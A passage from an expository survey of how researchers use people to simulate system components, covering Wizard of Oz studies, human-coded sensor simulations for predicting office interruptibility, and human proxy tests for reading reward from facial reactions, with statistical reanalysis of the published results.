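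Wizards are also inconsistent, both from one session to the next and from one wizard to another. Seven of the 20 people whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed named consistency as a challenge. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993), used software to address this. Their wizards simulated databases and advice systems that people questioned in typed language. For a simulated travel agency, the wizard chose from menus containing about 40 pages of ready-made text, and a program wrote the confirmation of each order. This fixes the wording and prevents spelling mistakes that would reveal a human was typing, but the wizard still decides which text to send. For some applications the team ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions before they were satisfied, which is a lot of preparation for a collection of about 150 dialogues.

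Training and written instructions don't fully prevent inconsistency or errors. In a 2010 study of a learning game that Pettersson and Wik discuss, wizards developed different styles despite having the same training and protocols. Turvy's wizard made several errors despite the scripts. Using several wizards keeps one person's habits from dominating the results, as Dahlbäck and colleagues argued, but it doesn't make any of the wizards more consistent. It also helps when testing a learning signal, because if only one wizard can make sense of what users provide, the researchers can look into what that wizard is doing differently.

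Nine of Schlögl's 20 interviewees mentioned delay, more than any other challenge. In a 2006 study of gestures for selecting parts of a three-dimensional brain image, some actions took the wizard over a minute to simulate, which frustrated users. Delay can also change the signal itself. In an experiment where children drummed on a tambourine for a robot to imitate, they drummed for longer when the robot was slow to respond, at least when it also showed facial expressions and gestures. In *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990), the operator used a shorthand machine instead of an ordinary keyboard, so that typing speed no longer limited the simulation. Dahlbäck and colleagues gave their wizard a one-click "Wait..." message, which acknowledged the user's input but didn't shorten the wait.

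Fatigue is harder to prevent. One experienced wizard told Pettersson and Wik that she could manage at most about three sessions a day. Research teams have rotated wizards or given each one a single channel, such as speech or gesture. Wizards in one such study said that sharing the work helped them manage stress, but they had to be equally skilled, or users would come to favour the channel that worked best. A language model playing the wizard wouldn't tire, but it would have far more knowledge than Turvy's rules allow.

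People also make different mistakes from machines. A speech recogniser that gets 95 percent of words right fails on the other 5 percent, including words it is supposed to know, and *Design by simulation* considers it almost impossible for a wizard to fail at that rate deliberately. Imitating an error rate that falls as the system adapts to a speaker would be harder still. Researchers can distort the user's voice so that the wizard really does mishear, but this adds to the wizard's already heavy workload. Alternatively, the wizard can type everything correctly and software can insert the errors. This produces the right number of errors if the wizard types fast enough, but getting the right kind requires knowing which words the future machine will confuse, and specifications rarely include that. Riek found that only two of the 54 robot studies (3.7 percent) reported measuring the wizard's own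 errors.

A wizard who knows what result the researchers hope for may make that result more likely. Maulsby and colleagues recommend that designers play the wizard themselves, because they then experience the users' difficulties first-hand. Pettersson and Wik add that the people who build a prototype learn to operate it much faster than others do. The best-qualified wizard is therefore often the person with the most to gain from a good result. Riek's reporting guidelines ask researchers to state whether the wizard knew the hypothesis, how many wizards there were, who they were and how they trained. They also ask how the experimenters controlled what the wizards recognised, what they produced and the errors they made. Readers can use this information to judge the risk of bias, but reporting it doesn't reduce that risk. Only 5.4 percent of the studies Riek reviewed reported any training before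 the experiment, though some researchers may have trained their wizards without mentioning it.

A wizard can deliberately influence a customer's mood. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) collected 2,148 written customer-service conversations from 179 people who believed they were dealing with an automatic agent. The wizards had instructions to leave each customer in a positive, neutral or negative mood. They succeeded most clearly with the negative target, while conversations with positive and neutral targets ended much alike. A wizard who only hopes for a result would presumably have a weaker effect, but a study of whether customers' messages reveal their mood should still keep the wizard from choosing that mood. The wizard shouldn't judge the mood either. Participants labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and their labels differed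 notably from those of outside readers, with the best agreement on neutral messages, gratitude and anger.

The last bias comes from the users, who adapt to whatever they think they are talking to. In *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems* (1991), Fraser and Gilbert compared 100 flight enquiries between people with 100 calls to a simulated service. Callers to the simulated service concluded that it was a computer, although nobody had told them what kind of service it was. Their speech differed significantly from speech in the human conversations and was generally easier for a computer to analyse. Recordings of people talking to each other would therefore have made the machine's task look harder than it was. Dahlbäck and colleagues similarly argue that recordings of people using existing systems are of limited use for designing better ones, because the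 users have already adapted to the old systems' limitations.

The usual remedy is to hide the wizard and tell participants the truth afterwards. This often works, although one team that recruited computer science students found them very suspicious. Dahlbäck and colleagues ran half of a 60-dialogue collection with users who knew they were writing to a person, to measure the effect of believing that the partner is a computer. But deception controls only what users believe about their partner. Users also adapt to how the partner talks, as Turvy's users did when they began to describe text by its punctuation. In the first pilot sessions, the wizard did not describe its searches aloud, and users had trouble saying what was different about a difficult case. A real program that learned silently would probably have had the same trouble getting hints from users, even with Turvy's rules of inference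 built in.

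## Testing office sensors before building them

Turvy's wizard both noticed what the user did and worked out what it meant. In the early 2000s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University separated these two jobs. They wanted a computer to tell when an office worker could be interrupted, so that a phone could warn the caller or an email program could hold back its chime. First, people took the place of sensors by noting what happened in recordings, and a learning algorithm used their notes to judge whether the worker could be interrupted. Then other people watched the same recordings and made the whole judgement themselves. Finally, the researchers built real sensors, so the simulation can be compared with them.

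### People in place of sensors

Many sensors might help show whether someone is busy. In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2003), Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues expected that building sensors first would mean putting a lot of effort into the wrong ones, so they began with recordings. They recorded video and audio in the offices of four university administrators for 14 to 22 working days each, 602 hours in all. About twice an hour, a loudspeaker prompted the occupant to rate their interruptibility from 1 (most interruptible) to 5 (least). The occupant was present for 672 of these prompts.

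The main target was whether the rating was a 5, which happened 32.0 percent of the time. Always guessing "not a 5" would therefore give a no-signal baseline accuracy of 68.0 percent.

Hired students watched the five minutes before each prompt in 15-second segments and marked 23 things that a sensor might detect. These included whether the occupant was talking, writing, on the phone or touching the keyboard, how many guests were there, and whether the door was open. The researchers had picked things that seemed likely to matter, that someone could plausibly build a sensor for, and that were visible or audible in the recordings. Coding took three to four minutes per minute of recording, so the 56 hours of selected material would have taken roughly 170 to 220 hours. Paying students for that work was surely cheaper than installing 23 kinds of sensor.

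To check the coders, the team had a random 5 percent of the material coded twice, and the two versions agreed 93.4 percent of the time. This raw percentage includes agreement by chance. For example, the door was open 98.6 percent of the time when the occupant was in, so two students who marked it open without looking would still have agreed. But most of the marks were simple matters of fact, such as whether somebody was on the phone. This is an advantage of simulating sensors, because a second person can check such facts, while only the occupant can say how interruptible they felt.

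The researchers then trained standard learning algorithms on the students' marks, using 90 percent of the reports for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times. The best was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests such as "is there a guest?". It was right 78.1 percent of the time. Three unrelated methods scored between 75.0 and 77.8 percent, so the choice of algorithm probably didn't limit accuracy.

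When the researchers ranked the features by how much each reduced uncertainty about the target, talking and telephone use took eight of the top nine places. In a later analysis of the same recordings, a simulated sensor for whether anybody in the room was talking gave 75.9 percent accuracy on its own. An engineer could conclude that a cheap microphone was worth trying before computer vision.

### People making the whole judgement

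The later analysis comes from a longer article by Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005). They also tested how well people could judge interruptibility from the recordings. Forty people, mostly students, watched clips of the administrators, none of whom they recognised. Each clip showed the last 15 or 30 seconds before a prompt, with sound. For each of 60 clips, every observer imagined walking into the office and rated how interruptible the person was on the same five-point scale.

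The observers matched the exact rating only 30.7 percent of the time, barely better than the 29.4 percent they would have scored by always answering "5". They were 76.9 percent accurate at telling a 5 from any other rating. The article compares this with the 68 percent baseline in its introduction, but the right baseline is 70.6 percent, because the observers saw clips for only 587 of the 672 reports. The researchers had removed the rest because they were sensitive or had technical faults. The two baselines imply that about half of the removed cases were 5s. Some were presumably private conversations, which would have been easy to judge.

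Half of the observers' ratings were too low, meaning they judged the person more interruptible than the person had reported, and only 19 percent were too high. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt tend to see others as available. The observers who were most confident in their judgements were no more accurate than the others.

Observers also relied on cues that didn't matter. Avrahami, Fogarty and Hudson later compared people's own reports with observers' estimates in more detail and found that a closed office door significantly affected the estimates but not the reports. A closed door is a sensible cue in everyday life, but a stranger has no way to learn that a particular group of workers doesn't use it that way.

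With new features and a more thorough search for useful combinations, the best model on the simulated sensors reached 82.4 percent, significantly better than the observers. The model and the observers had different evidence, so this result does not show that simple sensors reveal more than people can see.

The observers had the full picture and sound, including faces, tone of voice and what was said. The models had only the students' marks and the time of day, but the marks covered up to five minutes, while the observers' clips lasted 15 or 30 seconds. The last coded segment also included the moment of the prompt, whereas the clips stopped before it. The time of day may not have helped the models much, since one automatic selection method left the hour out of the 24 features it kept.

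It's unclear how much the longer window mattered. Observers did no better with 30 seconds than with 15, and most thought 15 was enough. Five minutes might still have helped, for instance by showing that a conversation had only just started.

The models' largest advantage was probably training. Each model learned from about 600 reports by the same four people it would be tested on, while the observers had six practice clips. A learning algorithm automatically corrects for administrators who call themselves busier than they look, and it can pick up some of their habits in using the scale. On the five-point version of the task, where such habits matter more, the best model scored 51.5 percent and the observers scored 30.7 percent.

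Part of the observers' shortfall may therefore have come from reluctance to answer "5" rather than an inability to tell the cases apart. Fogarty, Baker and Hudson (2005), in *Case studies in the use of ROC curve analysis for sensor-based estimates*, recommend ROC curves, which separate the two. An ROC curve plots the share of real 5s that an observer catches against the share of other clips wrongly called 5, as the observer's threshold for answering "5" moves. An observer who ranks the clips well but sets the threshold too high gets a good curve and a poor accuracy score.

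The 82.4 percent is also somewhat inflated. The search started with no features and repeatedly added or removed one from a pool of nearly 500, keeping changes that raised accuracy on the same 672 reports used for the final score. Some of those features will have helped by luck. The models did about as well as the observers when features were chosen by the simpler method, which didn't use the model's own accuracy. The results suggest that a trained model with crude marks can match untrained strangers with full video. It is unknown whether the model would beat colleagues, or strangers who had studied a few hundred labelled clips.

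### The scores in bits

Fano's inequality allows these results to be compared in bits. With only two possible answers, its last term is zero, so the information is at least H(Y) − h(e), the entropy of the target minus the entropy of the reader's errors. When 32 percent of reports are 5s, the target's entropy is 0.90 bits. An accuracy of 82.4 percent means an error rate of 0.176 and h(e) = 0.67 bits, so the information is at least 0.23 bits.

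For the observers, h(e) is 0.78 bits. Their clips had fewer 5s and an entropy of 0.87 bits, so the lower bound is 0.87 − 0.78 = 0.09 bits. Using 0.90 for the entropy would give 0.12 bits, which is too high.

| Reader and evidence | Accuracy | Baseline | Floor on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 15 or 30 seconds of video | 76.9% | 70.6% | 0.09 bits |
| Model, simulated talking sensor only | 75.9% | 68.0% | 0.11 bits |
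| Model, simulated sensors that are easy to build | 79.2% | 68.0% | 0.17 bits |
| Best model, all simulated sensors | 82.4% | 68.0% | 0.23 bits |

The observers were right more often than the talking sensor but have a lower floor, because their baseline was higher. The difference is too small to mean much. All of these floors are also calculated as if the measured accuracy were exact. Several people judged each clip, so the observers' 2,400 ratings provide less evidence than 2,400 independent ratings would. If only the 587 clips count as independent evidence, the observers' accuracy could plausibly be as low as 73.5 percent, with a floor of about 0.04 bits.

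Fano's inequality gives a close lower bound here. Hudson and colleagues report a full count of their decision tree's right and wrong predictions. The information in those predictions, calculated directly from the counts, is 0.155 bits, compared with the Fano bound of 0.146 bits.

The choice of scoring matters more. On the five-point scale, the observers' 30.7 percent gives a floor of almost zero. The same ratings, reduced to "5" or "not a 5", give a floor of 0.09 bits. Information about whether a rating is a 5 is also information about the rating itself, so the higher floor applies to the five-point target too. A team that counted only exact matches might have concluded that the recordings were useless.

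These figures depend on what the researchers counted as a 5. In 54 of the 672 cases, the occupant was present but didn't answer the prompt. Nearly all of these people were on the phone or talking to a guest, so the researchers recorded a 5 for them. That is a reasonable guess, but it means the researchers assigned a quarter of the 215 fives themselves, after seeing the same behaviour that the talking and telephone sensors detect.

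Hudson and colleagues say that leaving these cases out had very little effect on accuracy, but it would have raised the baseline. Without them, 161 of 618 reports are 5s, so always guessing "not a 5" is right 73.9 percent of the time. If the decision tree's accuracy stayed near 78.1 percent, its lead over the baseline shrank from ten points to about four, and its floor from 0.15 bits to 0.07. The sensors would still carry some information about what people actually said, but only about half as much as the published figures imply.

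Self-reports have other problems as a target. One administrator gave the most interruptible rating 31.5 percent of the time and another 6.6 percent, and it's hard to know whether their days or their standards differed. The observers also answered a slightly different question. They judged whether to walk in, while the administrators rated their own interruptibility when a loudspeaker prompted them. Nobody knows how much of the 0.90 bits a perfect observer could recover, because part of it may depend on moods and standards that have no observable effect in the room.

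### From simulated sensors to real ones

A student who hears voices and sees a visitor can mark "talking" almost without error, but a cheap sensor can't. To see how much this matters, Fogarty and colleagues ran silence-detection software on the sound from the old recordings. Its output predicted the students' talking mark with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 70.4 percent for always answering "not talking". Some of the errors came from the recording computer's fan, which reduced some conversations to a faint murmur.

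They then replaced the talking mark with the software's output and kept the students' marks for the telephone, keyboard and mouse, which real sensors could detect reliably. Even with a poor talking sensor, accuracy fell only from 79.2 to 76.9 percent, presumably because the telephone sensor caught many of the same conversations. This step is a cheap way to test the least reliable sensor before anyone installs the others.

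*Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Hudson and Lai, 2004) reports a trial with real sensors in the offices of ten people at a corporate research laboratory. Each office had a microphone on a high shelf away from fans, switches on the door and telephone, and two motion detectors. Software logged mouse and keyboard activity and the programs in use. A model built from 975 reports, of which 29.9 percent were 5s, was right 79.5 percent of the time, against a baseline of 70.1 percent. The same calculation as before gives a floor of 0.15 bits.

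That is very close to the 79.2 percent and 0.17 bits for the easy-to-build sensors in the simulation. The match is partly luck, because the trial had different workers and more sensors. The trial had the same problem with missing answers. The researchers told participants that not answering while on the phone would count as a 5, and the most useful single feature was whether the phone had been off the hook in the last 15 seconds.

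The researchers chose two managers because their work was closest to that of the four administrators, and eight other people because their working environments were different. The useful sensors changed with the job:

| Group | Accuracy | Baseline | First features selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two managers | 87.7% | 70.3% | Phone off the hook; mouse activity; talking for 3 of the last 5 minutes |
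| Five researchers who programmed | 81.1% | 68.0% | Talking for 30 of the last 60 seconds; mouse activity in a programming tool; typing |
| Three interns in shared offices | 80.1% | 73.6% | Mouse activity in a Java program; motion in the room; talking for 15 of the last 30 minutes |

Managers were more interruptible when using the mouse, probably because mouse use meant they weren't with anyone. Researchers were less interruptible when using the mouse in Visual Studio, a programming tool. Interns had a second person in the room, so brief talk said little about whether they could be interrupted, and the model used long conversations as the signal instead. In *Toolkit Support for Developing and Deploying Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Situations*, Fogarty and Hudson later used the contrast between managers and programmers to argue that such models should keep learning from each user.

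The simulation was a good guide for the managers, but it would have misled someone designing for programmers. Taking away the microphone cut accuracy from 87.7 to 81.6 percent for the managers, but only from 81.1 to 78.9 percent for the researchers, a drop that could easily be chance. More importantly, the simulation couldn't have shown the value of knowing which program was open. Hudson and colleagues had suspected that this would help, but their cameras couldn't read the screen, so the students couldn't mark it. People simulating sensors can only test those that someone has thought of, and only if the recordings show what the sensors would detect.

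Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the worst moments the model missed. The model for all ten workers identified only 135 of the 292 fives, so a phone that relied on it would still ring at more than half of those moments. It gave false alarms on only 43 of the 683 other reports. A designer could lower the threshold to catch more of the bad moments, but the phone would then hold back more welcome calls.

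### Programmers, and a sensor the simulation missed

The group studied programmers again in *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (Fogarty, Ko and colleagues, 2005), and this time set out the procedure as a general method. Researchers first record people at work and measure what they want to predict. They look through the recordings for things that might predict it, simulate sensors for those things by hand, and choose which sensors to build. They then build those sensors and test them on new data.

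Ten people fixed and extended a small paint program while a flashing icon interrupted them about every three minutes with a multiplication problem. They could choose when to click on it. The researchers used the delay before the click as the target instead of asking for ratings. This avoids the problems of self-report but measures something narrower, since a programmer who clicks at once may still resent the interruption.

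The team simulated 21 sensors from the screen recordings, including ones for reading code, searching, running the program and switching to another window. To their surprise, only editing code predicted the delay. So they built software that logged simple events such as keystrokes and text changes, and didn't attempt the harder job of recognising activities like browsing from sequences of events.

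The researchers chose delay as the target after noticing in the same recordings that people finished an edit before clicking, so the result for editing is less independent than it looks. Better evidence comes from 20 new participants and 475 interruptions, where the real sensor distinguished immediate responses from delayed ones with 71.8 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 58.5 percent.

Recent changes to the text were again the best single predictor, but alone they raised accuracy only to 62.1 percent. The next most useful feature was whether the programmer had just switched into or out of the programming environment. The hand-simulated sensors for the students' window switching and work outside the environment had shown no predictive value in the first ten recordings. Ten people may have been too few, or the switches too rare. The team could still use this feature because their software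 logged every event in the programming environment, including those that had looked useless in the simulation.

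## Reading reward from facial reactions

The observers in the interruptibility study judged strangers by watching them, and a robot could try to learn from people in the same way. Someone who sees a robot vacuum cleaner drive into a table leg may scowl at it without meaning to tell it anything. Reactions like this are *implicit feedback*, whereas ratings and button presses are explicit feedback. Implicit feedback requires no effort from the user, but it is hard to interpret. People smile from frustration as well as pleasure, they may react seconds before or after an event, and they may be reacting to something else.

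Cui and colleagues wanted to train a neural network to recover reward from such reactions. *Reward* is the number that a learning agent tries to maximize, so an agent that could read it from a face could learn a task that way. To understand what the network would have to do, the six authors tried to read the faces themselves, which they called a *human proxy test*.

### A taxi that drives badly on purpose

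In their game, Robotaxi, a small bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid. It gains 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. Whatever the bus reaches disappears, and another object of the same type soon appears elsewhere.

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three episodes each. To make them care about the score, the experimenters tied their pay to it. Everyone started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the bus for each episode. They gained $6 for every passenger and lost $1 or $5 for every collision, and at the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. The payments make it likely that the points match what the observer wants, since someone with no money at stake might enjoy the crashes.

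The experimenters told the observers that they were recording reactions for research, but didn't ask them to teach the bus anything. Earlier work had mostly used people who knew they were teaching. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, 498 trainers gave feedback by pressing keys, and a model predicted that feedback from their faces at the moment they pressed.

The bus followed one of three plans: go for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It chose a plan at random after reaching each object, and had a 10 percent chance of choosing again at every step. The observers therefore saw plenty of good and bad events, and the bus's destination gave no clue to which objects were valuable.

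### Six readers and seventeen faces

Each author watched one shortened episode from each of the 17 observers, with the game on one side and the observer's face on the other. Coloured masks hid what the objects were, and the background took the colour of the last object the bus had reached. Each author then ranked the three colours by reward.

The paper scores each ranking with *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of pairs of objects in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three objects make three pairs, so a perfect ranking scores 1, a ranking with one wrong pair scores 1/3, one with two wrong pairs scores −1/3, and a complete reversal scores −1.

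| Reader | Average tau over 17 observers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .569 | .004 |
| 2 | .216 | .185 |
| 3 | .098 | .319 |
| 4 | −.176 | .179 |
| 5 | .255 | .123 |
| 6 | .294 | .059 |
| Average | .209 | .078 |

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each reader's 17 scores with zero, the average expected from guessing. Because testing six readers gives six chances of a lucky result, the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by six, which gives .0083. Only the first reader's p-value is below this threshold.

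It is easy to work out how much luck could contribute. There are six possible orders, so a guesser scores 1 one time in six, 1/3 two times, −1/3 two times and −1 one time. The average is zero and the standard deviation is √((1 + 1 + 4/9)/6), or about 0.64. For the mean of 17 independent guesses it is 0.64/√17 = 0.155. (The guesses are independent only if the colours change from clip to clip. Otherwise a reader who settles on yellow in the first clip may stay with it.)

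The first reader's average is 3.7 of these standard deviations above zero. A guesser would do that well less than once in 5,000 attempts, and the best of six guessers would do so less than once in 800. This is stronger evidence than the published p-value suggests, because the Wilcoxon test does not use the exact distribution of guesses, which is known.

The other five results are weak evidence either way. If a reader's true tau is .2, the average over 17 observers has only a one in four chance of exceeding about .30, the value needed for significance at the ordinary .05 level. The Bonferroni threshold requires about .41, which this reader would miss nine times out of ten. Three of the five averages are between .216 and .294, which is consistent with modest skill. A study would need about 80 observers to give a reader with a true tau of .2 an 80 percent chance of passing even the .05 threshold.

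The readers probably differed in skill, since six equally skilled readers would get averages this far apart only about 3 percent of the time. But the best of six averages is usually inflated by luck, so the first reader's true tau is likely below .569.

The result can also be expressed in bits. If all six orders are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. The argument behind Fano's inequality works for an average tau as well as for an error rate. An average tau of .569 leaves at most 1.97 bits of uncertainty, so this reader extracted at least 0.6 bits per clip. At the pessimistic end of the range, allowing for six readers, the lower bound is only about 0.05 bits.

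### What the best reader may have been reading

Cui and colleagues conclude from the one clear success that the reactions contain "sufficient information to rank object rewards". But the person who succeeded had both the face and the bus's path to go on.

The bus's path alone may have revealed something about the objects' values. When the target was passengers, the bus's program set a penalty of 1 point for hitting roadblocks and 5 for parked cars. When the target was roadblocks, the penalty was 1 for passengers and 5 for parked cars, and when it was parked cars, 1 for passengers and 5 for roadblocks. Parked cars therefore carried the 5-point penalty under two plans, roadblocks under one and passengers under none. A larger penalty made a detour around an object more worthwhile, so on average the bus should have hit passengers most often and parked cars least often, which is also their true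 order of value. A reader who ranked the colours by how often the bus hit them could do slightly better than chance.

This clue is probably weak, because the bus could often avoid everything but its goal, and it seems unlikely to explain an average of .569. But Cui and colleagues could easily have measured it by having readers rank the colours with the face hidden. They compared their readers with random guessing but report no baseline of this kind.

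The readers had also designed the experiment. Their knowledge of the game matters more than their wish for the experiment to work, which couldn't tell them which colour was the passenger. They knew that exactly one object was good and that the bus sometimes turned for no reason, so they could discount a puzzled look at a sudden turn. They were also the most likely to recognise the clue in the bus's path. If the path were ruled out, none of this would count against a finding that the face holds information. But it does make the result a poor guide to how well an ordinary reader would do, or a network that has to learn all of this from 17 people.

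The display also gave the people reading the faces context that the planned network would lack. They could see an observer's face brighten as the bus approached a passenger and fall when the bus turned away, while the network would receive only the face around each event.

### From the readers to a neural network

The test was most useful as preparation for the model. Afterward, the authors listed seven gestures that had helped them, which were smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two authors then marked where each gesture started and stopped in the recordings, this time without seeing the game.

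Smiles were common but had little connection with good or bad events, though the readers had listed them as helpful and several earlier systems had treated them as approval. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, also mention evidence that people smile when a robot makes a mistake. Frowns tended to follow losses, and nods tended to follow gains.

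The gestures around the −1 and −5 events looked almost the same, which may explain much of the readers' error. A reader who always spots the passenger but guesses which of the two bad objects is worse will average a tau of .67, not far above the best reader's score.

The marks also showed that gestures tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, so the team searched only that range for the best stretch of video to give the network. That stretch began at the event and continued after it.

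Existing software turned each video frame into measurements of facial muscles and head position. The team added measurements of how fast the head was moving back and forth, because nods and shakes had seemed informative. The network used all these measurements to estimate the probabilities that an event was worth +6, −1 or −5. It was also trained on an *auxiliary task*, predicting the gestures the team had marked, which pushes a network with little data towards features that people already know are useful. The system then combined the probabilities from all the events in an episode to rank the objects.

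Cui and colleagues tested the network on one held-out episode from each observer. Its rankings beat chance with the auxiliary task (p = .0024) and without it (p = .0207).

Other attempts failed. A larger network trained directly on the video never did better than the base rates in training. Networks trained to predict other quantities, such as whether each move was the best one available, memorised the training data and did no better than a constant guess on new data. A team that had started with one of these might have given up on using faces, but the readers' success was a reason to keep trying. The first model that worked relied directly on the gesture marks.

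The team then tried the network live, using an observer's facial reactions to update estimates of the three rewards and adjust how the bus drove. In 9 of 10 sessions, the bus earned more than a random policy would. In 7 of 10, the agent ended up favouring rewards that lead to the best driving. If those are the two rankings with passengers on top, guessing would pick one of them a third of the time, and would do so in at least 7 of 10 sessions only about 2 percent of the time. Because of the pandemic, the observers were the authors' friends, who watched at home without pay or a practice drive. The authors suspect that this made the results worse, but it could also have made them better if friends were more expressive than strangers or guessed what the study was about.

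Fourteen of the original observers had watched a robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin, which earned it 2 points for each can and lost it 1 for anything else. The team adapted the network to give each movement a single score for how positive the faces looked, then ranked eight movements by their average score across observers. The ranking correlated with the points the arm had earned (tau = .70, p = .034). This is encouraging for a network trained on a different task, but eight movements is a very small sample.

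The network's success is only partly independent of the human test. The authors chose its features and time range after studying the same recordings, and the auxiliary task trained it to detect what they had noticed. The version without that task still used the head-movement features and the time range. For the main ranking test, the network had also trained on two other episodes from each observer, so it could learn individual habits. On the episodes the authors had watched, it generally did well with the observers they had read well and badly with those they had found difficult. Some faces may show more than others, or the network may have learned the authors' way of reading them.

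The network adds evidence on one point because it was not given the bus's path, but the number of hits could still have influenced its rankings. A network that made no use of the face and always gave the base rates from training would match the most common reward to the object the bus hit most often. Such a network would also beat chance if passengers were hit slightly more often throughout, unless the training balanced the three rewards. The live sessions are a more independent test because they used new people, but there were only ten of them.

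Learning from reactions to known rewards is a sound approach in general, given enough data. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove under standard assumptions that a model trained on behaviour paired with known rewards approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided the behaviour is of the same kind in training and in use. Data from seventeen people watching one game are a long way from that limit.

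### A hundred paid readers

No later study appears to have repeated the Robotaxi ranking with new readers. The closest is *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023), which fixes several of the ranking's weaknesses. It was led by Qiping Zhang, one of EMPATHIC's two lead authors. In the study, 60 people in virtual reality followed a robot through a warehouse. The robot sometimes navigated well, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes went the wrong way. At intervals the simulation froze, and the person rated from 1 to 5 how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were.

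The readers were 100 people recruited online, who got a small bonus for each correct answer. They predicted the ratings from 120 eight-second clips. Some saw only an animated face that reproduced the follower's eye and lip movements. Others saw only a map showing the robot, the follower, the follower's gaze, nearby people and the destination. A third group saw both. The map-only condition is the control that the Robotaxi test lacked.

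The researchers also trained several models on 2,280 other examples. This table gives the share of exact matches for the readers and for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and was generally the best of the models:

| Evidence | Readers: competence | Readers: surprise | Readers: intention | Model: competence | Model: surprise | Model: intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
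| Face only | 19% | 20% | 21% | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Map only | 40% | 30% | 37% | 52% | 40% | 43% |
| Both | 42% | 32% | 41% | 52% | 34% | 41% |

Random answers drawn from the distribution of ratings matched 18 to 23 percent of the time, so people who saw only the face did no better than guessing. Adding the face to the map significantly reduced people's errors only for intention. That improvement may not be due to the face, because people in the combined condition saw the map alone first, then again with the face.

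The model seems to have got some information from faces that a hundred motivated people couldn't use, but less than the table suggests, because a model can beat random answers by always giving the most common rating. The F1 measure penalises a model for neglecting the rarer ratings. On F1, the face-only model scored about the same as random answers for competence (0.19 against 0.18), but it still beat them for surprise (0.29 against 0.19) and intention (0.28 against 0.21).

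This doesn't contradict the Robotaxi result. Robotaxi readers watched a whole episode and could combine reactions to many events before giving one answer, while each answer here rested on eight seconds of an animated face. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the animation may have lost subtle expressions. Robotaxi observers also had money at stake and only the bus to watch. But the map-only readers show how much people can work out without seeing a face, and without that control, this information would have seemed to come from the face.

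Candon and colleagues used a similar control with models instead of readers. They recorded 194 people playing Space Invaders with a computer-controlled partner. Models then predicted which partner behaviour each player preferred, either with or without access to the player's facial and body reactions. Both versions had the player's survey answers. They concluded that the reactions can help with the predictions.

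### Mouse movements and brain recordings

Researchers have since used implicit feedback other than facial reactions. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang et al., 2026) uses what people do while assembling pizzas with a robot, along with button presses. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze while 59 people read answers from language models. For 695 pairs of answers, models given only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55 percent of the time. A model that also used the mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent.

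If the two answers in a pair were equally likely to win, 64 percent accuracy guarantees only 0.06 bits of information per pair. The accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later tested on. Still, a weak signal could be valuable if every user provides it without effort. Testing a person in place of the algorithm would be simple, since the person could watch a replay of the mouse movements and guess which answer the user liked.

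That isn't possible with a brain recording. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and an untrained person sees only wavering lines. When somebody notices a mistake, the lines contain a brief pattern called an *error-related potential*, which a trained program can often detect. If a person couldn't find the pattern, that would show nothing about the recording, so a program has to read it. If the program fails, the team again can't tell whether the problem is in the signal or the program.

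In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used such a program to reward a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles. At each step the program estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error, and the arm received 1 − p as part of its reward. For most of the 12 people, the program was right between 70 and 90 percent of the time. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts, compared with none when its only feedback was a reward for success and a penalty for collisions. With a detailed hand-written reward, it succeeded in 54 percent.

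But the 12 people never saw this arm. Their EEG was recorded in an older experiment, while they watched a different robot, and Kim and colleagues replayed the recordings during the simulation. An old recording can carry information about this arm's mistakes only if an "error" recording is selected when the arm goes wrong, which requires already having a way to detect the mistake. The experiment therefore shows that an arm can learn from a reward with as many errors as EEG decoding produces, but not that the brain of someone watching the arm would supply that reward.

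The best weight for the decoded signal is also unsettled. Kim and colleagues got their best results with the largest weight they tried, 0.7. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), which also trains a robot arm, the success rate was 22 percent without the signal, 37 percent at a weight of 0.3, and 14 percent at 0.5. The results varied so much between runs that these differences may be partly due to chance.

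Other researchers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to track blood oxygen in the brain. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes using it to estimate how well an agent is doing, whereas error-related potentials usually give only a yes or no. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) trains a robot on a small set of existing recordings. People could still test the last step for signals like these by watching a masked game like Robotaxi, with the decoder's output in place of the face, and trying to rank the objects.

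## Medical images in which models find what experts do not see

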